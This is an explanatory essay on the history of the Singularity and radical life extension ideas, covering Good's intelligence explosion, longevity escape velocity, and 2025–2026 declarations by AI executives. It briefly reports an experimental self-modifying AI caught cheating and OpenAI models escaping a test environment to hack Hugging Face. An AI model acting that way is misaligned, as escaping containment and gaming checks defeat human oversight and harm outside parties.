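# The Singularity and Radical Life Extension: How the Ideas Became Mainstream and Whether They Help Forecasting

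## What the Singularity and radical life extension mean

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or predict. Radical life extension means lengthening human life by decades or more, past the age of about 120 that the oldest people have reached, by slowing ageing or repairing the damage it does. The two ideas have long attracted the same audience, though one concerns computing and the other biology. Many of their early supporters were transhumanists, members of a movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits.

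*Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* (2009), a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, includes an exchange between de Grey, a British gerontologist who campaigns to end ageing, and an interviewer for *h+*, a transhumanist magazine. The interviewer said that within about five years, talk of the Singularity and radical life extension had become "much more mainstream and acceptable", then asked whether the Singularity was a helpful frame for thinking about the future or just a complication. De Grey thought it was helpful because people find it very hard to think about nonlinear change and need a standard example to practise on. He was thinking mainly of Ray Kurzweil's version but added "really all versions". However, the versions differ on what a forecaster can do.

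### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. The word's link with technology goes back to an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which the mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about technology that kept accelerating, until history seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam gave no mechanism or date. He also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely straight after the war did not happen.

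The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also recognized that this limited what he could predict, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

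Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that the singularity would be caused by the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, through AI, computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and thought von Neumann had been considering only ordinary progress. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

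The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its largest readership with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. The book gives 2045 as the date. Kurzweil expects growth rates to remain finite, and he thinks only people who have not merged with their machines will experience the change as a rupture.

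### Three senses of the word

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who helped found the institute that ran the Singularity Summit conferences, complained that people were mixing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three of these ideas and identified a modest core claim and a strong claim in each. He argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another.

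In the sense of accelerating change, the Singularity means that advances in technology help produce further advances, so progress speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim adds that the improvement follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. By Kurzweil's figures, if the rate of progress doubles every ten years from 2000, twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate takes about fourteen years, the next twenty years' worth takes seven, and the whole century contains some twenty thousand years' worth. (A rate that doubles smoothly gives nearer fifteen thousand, but both figures are far above the one hundred that a constant rate would give.) This sense of the Singularity lends itself to extrapolation, but its weak point is the assumption that the curve will keep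 its shape.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky called the Event Horizon. In this view, humans have produced all social and technological progress so far, and something smarter will produce a fundamentally different future. The strong claim is that this future is wholly unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky's example was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level. But a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still sensibly bet on it to win, so the example does not show that the future is wholly unpredictable. Some broad outcomes beyond the horizon may be predictable even if the details are not.

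The third sense is Good's loop, the intelligence explosion. If technology can produce minds better than the best human ones, and if those minds can improve on themselves, progress speeds itself up. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is k, one initial improvement leads to 1 + k + k² + … improvements in all, which comes to 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the process continues until it reaches a physical limit. But k may not stay constant, since researchers may find the easy improvements first.

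A forecaster using this sense has to find out whether the condition holds, and can't simply read a date off a chart. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the loop into three, for software, chip technology and chip production, and any of them might or might not be strong enough. The software loop probably closes first, because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

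The ideas of accelerating change and a prediction horizon conflict the most. Yudkowsky pointed out that a forecaster who extends a curve of computing power to 2099 must assume that smarter-than-human machines arrive somewhere along it and that the world remains predictable afterwards. The idea of an intelligence explosion also conflicts with such a curve, because progress would speed up once machines did the research.

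Vinge's own essay partly avoids this problem. It estimates when superhuman intelligence will appear largely from the steady trend in computer hardware, and offers only analogies for what follows. It is consistent to extrapolate up to the horizon and make no predictions beyond it. Kurzweil, however, calls it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the event horizon, and describes a civilisation that remains human in character and eventually fills the universe with intelligence. Even if his dates turned out to be right, that would be very little evidence for this description.

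### Longevity escape velocity

Most medical progress postpones death by a little and leaves the person a year closer to it every year. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which that stops being true. Suppose someone has R years of remaining life expectancy, lives through one more year, and benefits from medical advances worth g years over the same period. What remains is about

R − 1 + g

so remaining life expectancy rises only if g is greater than one. (Strictly, living through a year costs slightly less than a year of expectancy, because the earlier average already allowed for the people who died.) With 20 years left and advances worth 1.5 years, the person ends the year with 20.5.

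De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, stated the condition in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10% a year, a person turning 81 would face the same risk as at 80. If the risk fell faster than that, the person would be less likely to die at 81 than at 80. De Grey complained that the economists whose essays he was reviewing had not considered falls of more than 2% a year. The philosopher Bostrom (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension*, noted that life expectancy in the best-performing country had risen by three months a year for 150 years. That is a quarter of the required pace, and it overstates progress for old people because much of the gain came from saving children.

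De Grey expected to close the gap by repairing the body's damage. In a 2009 talk, he compared the body to a vintage car, which outlasts its design because the owner keeps fixing it. He thought the first therapies would miss some kinds of damage and so give a middle-aged patient perhaps 30 extra years. But researchers would have 15 or 20 years to improve the therapies before the patient needed the next round. If each round repairs enough of what the last one missed, the patient grows biologically younger while getting older by the calendar. This reasoning underlies his most quoted kind of claim, that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. In the 2004 paper, that claim depends on death rates at all ages falling by 10% a year indefinitely.

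### The link between the two ideas, and the case for separating them

Kurzweil described long life as one result of the Singularity. He expected machine intelligence to keep improving its own design while nanotechnology let people control matter at the molecular scale. These advances would produce nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which would reverse any ageing that biotechnology had not already dealt with. People would then live as long as they wanted.

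For individuals, the practical conclusion is to try to stay alive until advanced AI arrives. *celebrating*, an anniversary page for Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, lists his earlier book *Fantastic Voyage* (2004) with the subtitle "live long enough to live forever". Kurzweil turned 57 in 2005, so he would have to live to 97 to reach 2045, his predicted date for the Singularity. The research overview *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* makes a similar argument in more technical terms. It suggests that today's narrow AI could find drug combinations that slow ageing and markers that measure it, helping people now alive to reach escape velocity and "survive until more advanced AI appears".

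Michael Anissimov, a blogger who wrote in favour of both ideas, objected to conflating them. Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity* (2007) quotes him as saying that lives of 200 or 300 years were very plausible, and that he expected to see them barring an existential disaster, but that they had very little to do with the Singularity. He wrote that people associate the two as they might associate house mice with raccoons, because both animals live where there are many humans.

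De Grey had advised the Singularity Institute and had spoken about longevity and the Singularity together at its 2006 summit (de Grey, 2007, *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*). Yet in the *h+* interview he largely agreed with Anissimov. He saw the defeat of ageing as one event in the history of technology, and the only strong connection he saw between the two ideas was the mindset that draws people to both. In his 2009 talk, he added that the Singularity needs progress to accelerate, whereas escape velocity can survive a slowdown. On his model, each new round of therapy may repair a smaller share of the remaining damage than the round before and still keep the patient ahead of ageing.

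He did keep a causal link, expecting that computers much smarter than people could solve the hard problems of ageing much sooner. That is compatible with Anissimov's point, but it means a careful forecast of life extension needs three probabilities: that superhuman AI arrives, that people live much longer if it does, and that they live much longer if it does not. With invented figures of 50%, 60% and 10%, the overall chance of much longer lives is 35%. The second figure should be below 100%. Vinge thought immortality achievable in the most benign version of the Singularity, but he counted human extinction among the other possibilities. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly therefore bears on life extension only through that second figure, and evidence from the biology of ageing is almost irrelevant to forecasts of AI.

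### Predictions, forecasts and scenarios

Vinge's window is a prediction because it specifies an outcome and a time, so anyone can check it at the end of 2030. A probabilistic forecast also states how likely the outcome is, such as a 30% chance by 2040. Showing that such probabilities are wrong takes a long series of forecasts rather than one result. Events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

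Foresight differs from forecasting. Its practitioners work out several possible futures, called scenarios, so that an organisation can see how its plans would fare in each. A scenario can be useful even if it never comes true. Vinge also wrote one, in which machines never wake up. He suggested that an early sign of this future would be hardware improvement beginning to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would live in a golden age that was also the end of progress.

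Foresight practitioners worry most about the default future, the single future that people plan for without having examined it. Kurzweil described an example from a 2003 conference held by *Time* magazine, where nearly every speaker modeled the next fifty years on the past fifty. The Singularity may lead such an audience to question its default, but it may also become the new default. Even a person whom the idea helps to question the default could make worse probability estimates than before.

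### What would count as mainstream

Vinge expected the Singularity to loom larger over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace". Whether that has happened depends on whether one measures attention, institutional adoption or acceptance. Attention is the easiest to measure, by counting news stories, web searches and book sales. Institutional adoption means that companies, universities or governments commit money or staff to an idea, or make rules to support it. Acceptance depends on what people believe and want, and the only way to find that out is to ask them.

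Early reports that the Singularity had caught on mostly describe public attention or come from insiders. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity's Time in the Sun* (2009) relayed Anissimov's observation that the Singularity had gained more public attention than transhumanism had. De Grey's *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009) went further and called the idea mainstream, but based this on opinion in the "technologically sophisticated circles" he belonged to.

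Even mockery can bring an idea more attention. Yudkowsky's list ends with a fourth meaning that he dreaded, the one people pick up from a blog post about a newspaper article. In that version, some crazy nerds believe that something huge is coming, and it is a religion for geeks. De Grey's audiences found escape velocity much more ridiculous than 30 extra years of healthy life, although he considered escape velocity far less speculative. Institutions can also adopt only part of an idea. A drug company may pay for research on ageing even if none of its directors expects anyone to live to 200. Accepting an idea can mean thinking it likely or wanting it to happen, and a person may think superhuman machines likely by 2040 but want a law against building them.

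## How Singularity talk reached the press, business and government

Vinge first presented his essay *Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute (Vinge, 1993). *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the Californian counterculture, printed a revised version that winter. For the next dozen years, most of the discussion stayed on transhumanist mailing lists. An organised effort to reach outsiders began in 2006, and investors and executives were among its first targets.

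### Conferences for investors and engineers, 2006 to 2009

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* says that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called, started the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who had become a venture capitalist. Yudkowsky had helped found the institute, a nonprofit. Stanford University was the official host of the first Summit, on 13 May 2006. When Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the institute the driving force behind the event, the institute's head, Tyler Emerson, wrote in to say that Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was organising it. A university's name was useful to an idea that few academics had written about, as was Thiel's, which the same post predicted would carry great weight in "monied circles".

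The organisers also wanted press coverage. The release that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a transhumanist mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* named a publicist for "business press, bloggers". An events listing by michaelroyames (2006) describes a free one-day event with about 1,800 seats and speakers including Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the novelist Cory Doctorow.

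The idea reached engineers in June 2008, when *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional association for engineers, published a special report on the Singularity. Much of it was hostile. The magazine's essay *Waiting for the Rapture* treated the hope of uploading one's mind into a computer as the latest version of an ancient wish to escape death. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) argued against the whole story, calling it "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong" in his subtitle. Nanowerk's announcement, *The singularity* (2008), criticized the debate for "too much fixation on death avoidance".

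IEEE's sceptical special issue gave the Singularity a great deal of publicity, and readers did not necessarily see the issue as sceptical. In *The singularity*, the blogger Jason Kottke recommended it as full of startling ideas. On Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers, jbcarr83 (2008) wrote in *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity* that the view in most of the articles was that the Singularity would happen. The thread drew 483 comments.

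By 2009 the Summit had become a paid event in New York. Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 attendees, a weekend ticket price of $498 and that Thiel had given the institute over $100,000. De Grey spoke on ageing, and the philosopher David Chalmers was also on the programme. The Singularity Institute (2009) had advertised the chance to "network with strategic business leaders" and reminded reporters that an earlier Summit had made the front page of the *San Francisco Chronicle*. An *h+* interviewer told de Grey that year that the subject had become much more mainstream, and the claim had some basis, at least as far as attention was concerned.

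### Singularity University and the general press, 2009 to 2012

Kurzweil then founded Singularity University with Peter Diamandis, the head of a foundation that offers large prizes for technical feats such as private spaceflight. It was a university in name only, and it operated from NASA's Ames Research Center in California with help from Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. According to Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream*, the regular course cost $15,000 and a ten-week graduate course cost $25,000, and the students were chief executives, inventors and investors who came to hear about AI, biotechnology, robotics and energy. The school exposed people with money to the word "Singularity", but its enrolment is poor evidence that they accepted the idea, because an executive could easily find the courses useful while thinking the Singularity itself was nonsense.

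In June 2010 *The New York Times* ran a two-page feature on Kurzweil and Singularity University in its Sunday business section. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that had already covered the 2009 Summit, called the feature "fairly respectful". Because *Reason* regarded the *Times* as the guardian of conventional wisdom, it took the feature as proof that the Singularity had become a mainstream idea. The feature also linked the Singularity to radical life extension, reporting that Diamandis had told a class he aimed to live 700 years and had insisted he was serious when the students chuckled.

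One respectful article in a business section is weak evidence for a headline about going mainstream. John Horgan, a science journalist, objected to the article itself in *Singularity Schtick* (Scientific American, 2010). He was familiar with the movement, having contributed to the *IEEE Spectrum* issue and debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, which he called "a revival meeting for the faithful".

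Horgan thought the *Times* had implied that the Singularity deserved serious attention because clever, successful people believed in it. He answered that he knew clever, successful Catholics and Buddhists, but their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. This part of his rebuttal also applies to the celebrity endorsements that followed.

Horgan also disputed Kurzweil's argument that the brain must be far simpler than it looks because its design fits into a compressed genome of about 50 million bytes. He wrote that neuroscience and genetics kept finding more complexity, and he cited reports that the human genome project had yielded little medicine after ten years and that trials of Alzheimer's drugs kept failing. His objections are reasonable against a forecast of imminent immortality but weaker against one of machine intelligence, because the AI systems of the 2020s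 were built by training large networks on data, without reverse-engineering a brain.

Finally, Horgan noted that Kurzweil sold books, lectures, films, university courses and a line of longevity supplements, and consulted for the Pentagon. Horgan wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own "schtick". A commercial motive is a reason to check Kurzweil's claims more carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

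The subject reached academic philosophy in the same year, when Chalmers turned his Summit talk into a paper, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He restated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in three steps: there will be human-level AI; if so, there will soon be AI that exceeds the human level; and if so, there will soon be AI as far above people as people are above mice. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as war or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers did not adopt Kurzweil's dates. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to appear and decades for machines to go beyond it.

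In February 2011 *Time* magazine brought the predicted date to the general public with the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The line attached Kurzweil's year for the Singularity to the end of death, the same combination Anissimov had objected to. In December 2012 Google hired Kurzweil, who had built pioneering text- and speech-recognition products, as a director of engineering to improve how computers handle language. Supporters could nevertheless present the hire as a major company's endorsement of the Singularity.

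### A change of vocabulary, 2013 to 2024

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Over the following decade, the people who raised money and made policy for advanced AI mostly used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) instead of "Singularity". Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the human one, and AGI usually means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.

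The idea of the Singularity may have spread by dropping its name, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best evidence for this. Early in the book, he explained that he avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had acquired millenarian, techno-utopian associations. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion and wrote about it as a problem of control. The book reached an audience that Kurzweil's had not, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it publicly.

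The companies also described their goal as general intelligence rather than the Singularity. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, said it aimed to build general-purpose intelligence. OpenAI, which Musk and Sam Altman helped to start in 2015, adopted a charter in 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company can set out to build such systems and tell investors how close it is. "The Singularity" is harder to use as a business goal because the term refers to what happens to everybody afterwards.

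The chronology supports the claim less well. The headline of the 2006 press release was "Singularity Summit At Stanford Explores Future Of 'Superintelligence'", so the same people used both words from the first Summit. AGI had a separate history. Future Memes (2006), a blog, described the Stanford Summit and an AGI workshop held in Maryland a week later as the gatherings of two movements, and it criticized the Singularity people in particular for lacking a common vocabulary. Singularity was never the name of the AGI researchers' field, so they hadn't dropped the word.

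The institute agreed to change its name mainly so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University, which had taken over the Summit in late 2012, rather than to escape ridicule. Kurzweil kept using the word "Singularity" and published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024.

Contacts made through the Singularity movement also mattered more than the term itself. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, used the 2010 Singularity Summit to approach Thiel, who became one of their first backers. DeepMind did not use the word "Singularity" to describe its work. Google bought the company in 2014.

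The Singularity gained much of its early press attention under that name. Companies and research institutes later adopted one part of the idea, machine intelligence beyond the human level, under other names, but mostly left out uploaded minds, nanobots and immortality. It is impossible to tell from documents whether the change of words caused the adoption, because AI was improving at the same time. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, persuaded far more people that machine intelligence was worth discussing than any choice of terms could have.

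### Altman's gentle version, 2025

Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, revived the word on 10 June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog essay that opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Of the three senses of the term, this sounds like a prediction horizon followed by an intelligence explosion. The rest of the essay is much closer to accelerating change, and it gives dates that no one past a prediction horizon could reliably give. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights and thought 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world.

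His main claim was that the Singularity feels ordinary to people living through it. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" and that "the singularity happens bit by bit". An exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it, so no single day would stand out. He also described the use of AI tools in AI research as a "larval version" of "recursive self-improvement", which is the current name for Good's loop, though he acknowledged that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without help.

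The essay described OpenAI as "before anything else" a company for superintelligence research. It recommended making superintelligence cheap and widely available once the problem of aligning AI with human wishes had been solved, which would also benefit OpenAI commercially as a seller of the technology. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi thanked Altman for publishing his views but accused him of trying to convince readers that all would be well, when Zvi thought that by default it would not be. In *Fortune*, Kahn (2025) thought Altman might be right about the event horizon but saw no assurance that the Singularity would be gentle, because researchers had just caught an experimental self-modifying system trying to cheat.

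### The declarations of 2026

Musk went further on 4 January 2026, when he posted "We have entered the Singularity" on X, his social network; Pa Rock's Ramble (2026), a personal blog, recorded the date. Two days later, a long interview with him appeared on Diamandis's podcast. The transcript in Singju Post (2026) opens with Diamandis saying it was "crystal clear" to him that "we are living through the singularity". Musk replied that he was less optimistic than Diamandis but increasingly inclined to think Diamandis was right. Diamandis also used the episode to promote a newsletter that he said would let readers "see the future 10 years ahead of anybody else".

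The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reported that Musk described the Singularity as a point of no return, like an event horizon, at which AI surpasses human intelligence and brings an age of abundance. The dispatch began with the news that xAI, Musk's AI company, had just closed a $20 billion funding round.

Musk was inconsistent about how far the Singularity had progressed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month, he predicted that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year and would be by the next year at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026). If the Singularity is defined as AI surpassing human intelligence, his prediction implied that it had not happened yet. On 31 January, he wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" in reaction to a social network on which AI agents posted to one another, Fortune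 (2026) reported.

Electrek (2026), a site that covers electric vehicles, connected these statements to Tesla's second consecutive year of falling sales. It interpreted them as an attempt to tie the carmaker to enthusiasm about AI, and noted that Musk had predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. The missed date is a good reason to give his next date little weight. The falling sales are at most weak evidence of his motive, since he had already made such claims for years while Tesla was doing well.

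Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, ended Google's annual developer conference on 19 May 2026, after more than two hours of product announcements, by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." TelecomLive's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' remarks on AI at I/O* (2026) reported audible gasps and said the industry usually kept such language for podcasts and late-night posts. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, found the phrase unexpected from Google, though not from its rivals.

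The line was deliberate. Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that the company had "debated it back and forth". Asked what he meant, he said that in his interpretation the term "means the era that we're in". He pointed to faster work in parts of science and mathematics, and to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, which were starting to be useful. At Stanford he was more careful, saying, "Ten years from now, I think we'll realize that we were standing in the ..." (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He was predicting how people will look back on the present, so nobody can check the forecast before 2036.

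"We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said in a podcast episode released on 25 July, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", and that it would be "hugely positive". He also called the visions of some unnamed competitors "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. Only days before the episode, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026) reported the singularity remark on breakfast television, along with the news that Altman would show OpenAI's newest model to the Trump administration.

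Musk also responded to the Hugging Face incident with "We are in the Singularity." Brian Jackson, an outside analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said escaping a test environment was one part of the Singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez also noted that in Altman's gradual version, each new capability can count as another sign that the Singularity has arrived. Because nearly any advance would then confirm Altman's claim, each advance is weak evidence for it.

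Not everyone in AI adopted the term "Singularity". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, preferred "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Google DeepMind used both vocabularies. Six months after Hassabis spoke of the Singularity on Google's main stage, one of the company's research scientists published the essay *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), which has section headings about AGI, "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and recursive self-improvement, but none about the Singularity.

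In 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote a counterpart to Horgan's essay, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He attributed the news to "CEO said a thing" journalism and complained that none of the speakers had defined the term. He went through several definitions, including loss of human control, merger with machines and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and judged that none had been met. He thought "foothills" was a safer word.

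His complaint about definitions was largely fair to Altman and Musk, and journalists had been defining the Singularity for them. ABC News called it the threshold at which AI can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez described it in *Fortune* as AI surpassing humans. Readers of the two accounts would have had different ideas of what Altman had announced.

### Jack Clark at the International Monetary Fund

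Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, gave a fuller definition on 17 October 2026 in the Per Jacobsson lecture in Bangkok, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. He published the text as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*. He defined the Singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that "it is hard for humans to keep up", and he believed that 2026 had provided convincing evidence that it had begun. He told the audience, "The singularity is here," although in his written introduction he referred to its "early stages".

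This definition is about speed and doesn't require Good's ultraintelligent machine or a prediction horizon. Clark quoted Vinge's line that "our models must be discarded", which, taken literally, would include economic models. Yet he told policymakers to expect faster progress across all of science, with great wealth and great danger. According to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news agency, he said that an internal Anthropic model projected US output of $44 trillion in 2030, compared with a little over $30 trillion now, provided that the technology kept improving.

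Clark wanted governments to act on the forecast by cooperating internationally on unusually strict rules, with the closest human oversight in biology, where AI can already design new viruses. He said a few years were left to build safeguards. He also said that AI remained under human control, but 财联社 described the Singularity as AI development outrunning human control, a stronger claim than Clark made.

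Anthropic was preparing to go public the following month, and 财联社 reported that its expected valuation had recently fallen from about $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. A lecture on how AI will transform the world economy could help such a sale. But a company that only wanted to please investors would have little reason to ask several hundred officials for strict regulation. Clark openly described himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people responsible for it.

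By November the business press had a standard story about the singularity. *Fortune* published a package called "Welcome to the singularity", and its article of the same name (Kahn, 2026) collected the year's declarations, including a letter in which the founders of the payments company Stripe called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". *Fortune*'s *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted Kurzweil on merging brains with machines and identified him as an adviser to a company that makes brain-computer interfaces. He had been the main subject of coverage in 2010, but now he was one voice alongside the heads of the largest AI companies.

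### Governments as hosts and listeners

Government agencies were involved throughout this history, usually as hosts or customers. NASA sponsored the symposium where Vinge spoke and later housed Singularity University, and the Pentagon paid for Kurzweil's advice. These arrangements did not commit the agencies to any belief about the future.

The IMF similarly gave Clark a prestigious lecture and an audience of finance officials, and the news travelled widely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) led with the economic projection, while Bhatt, in *Bangkok*, introduced the lecture to readers in Mauritius under the title "Keeping It Human". EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) discussed the lecture alongside a staff note from the IMF's own economists, who were more restrained. They wrote that infrastructure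 and adoption would shape the economic gains from AI, as economists say of most new technologies.

Government officials have occasionally mentioned the Singularity. In 2007 the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress published a study of nanotechnology that discussed a possible Singularity in the coming decades. President Barack Obama said in a 2016 interview with *Wired* that most people were worrying about their jobs rather than the Singularity. Neither the study nor the interview led to a policy built around the idea. Governments that regulate AI write rules for models, uses and risks, which they can define in law, but it is unclear what a law about the Singularity would require.

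### What documents can establish

Articles and keynotes are good evidence of attention because they record who discussed the Singularity and when. They show that the idea reached engineers in 2008, readers of the *Times* business pages in 2010, and an IMF audience in 2026. However, a list of prominent articles doesn't show what share of the news was about the Singularity. *Time* covers hundreds of subjects a year, and only a count over many years could show whether that share grew steadily or came in bursts.

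They are also good evidence of adoption, if one is precise about what an institution adopted. Axios reported that investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a company that pursues self-improving AI. This is a real commitment to one sense of the Singularity, but it requires very little confidence that the company will succeed. An investor who is 98% sure that such a company will fail and return nothing can still justify investing, because a 2% chance of getting back a hundred times the money makes the expected payout twice the stake.

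Public statements are even harder to interpret. Altman and Musk may have meant exactly what they said, but both also had something to sell, so they would probably have said much the same thing whether or not they believed it. The success of people who believe in the Singularity is no evidence that it is happening, as Horgan pointed out in his reply to the *Times*.

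## How radical life extension became an industry and a political subject

Advocates of life extension faced scientific gatekeepers, whereas the Singularity belonged to no academic field. Gerontology, the study of ageing, already existed when de Grey began his campaign, and many of its leading researchers wanted nothing to do with him.

### SENS and the gerontologists

De Grey called his repair programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. It sorts the damage of ageing into seven kinds, including lost cells that the body doesn't replace, mutations in the cell's energy-producing mitochondria, and waste that builds up inside and between cells. He proposed a repair for each, such as stem cells for the lost cells and enzymes for the waste. He argued that doctors could repair the damage without first understanding how the body's chemistry produces it.

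In November 2005, 28 gerontologists attacked the programme in *EMBO Reports*, a molecular biology journal. According to Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?*, they accused de Grey of seriously harming their field by promoting an agenda without scientific support. A critical account of SENS on senescence.info, a reference site on the biology of ageing, quotes their statement that the programme was "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists. Their most concrete objection was that none of the proposed repairs had lengthened life even in simple laboratory organisms.

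Another objection is statistical. Only about 20% of drugs succeed in clinical trials, according to senescence.info, and SENS needs several difficult therapies to work. If seven therapies each had an independent 20% chance, all seven would succeed about once in 78,000 tries. But if researchers tested ten independent candidates for each kind of damage, the chance of at least one success in all seven categories would rise to about 45%. The objection therefore weakens if somebody pays for many attempts. The calculation also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that these seven kinds of damage drive ageing, which senescence.info describes as far from proven.

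The controversy brought de Grey publicity. Huber Warner, who led the *EMBO Reports* article, debated him soon afterwards and then invited him to write up his talk for publication. In July 2005, de Grey and *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, had already offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve learned debate. In July 2006 the judges decided that nobody had done so, but they did not endorse SENS. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006), one of the losing entrants, warned of the risk of letting non-experts judge the matter and wrote that more than two dozen scientific colleagues shared his team's view of SENS's "extreme technical deficiencies". The contest set a very low standard for SENS, and meeting it showed only that the programme deserved debate.

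Thiel, who had just helped start the Singularity Summit, pledged $3.5 million to de Grey's foundation that September, a large sum for a fringe programme but a very small one for drug development.

### Immortality in New York, ageing research at Google

In June 2013 Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, held the Global Future 2045 congress in New York, with Kurzweil and Diamandis among the speakers. Itskov promised "cybernetic immortality". He said people would control robot bodies by thought by 2020, move their living brains into such bodies by 2025, copy their personalities into artificial brains by 2035 and inhabit bodies made of light by 2045. No one has achieved the 2025 goal of moving a human brain into a robot. The plan ended in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted for the Singularity, and largely bypassed the biology of ageing.

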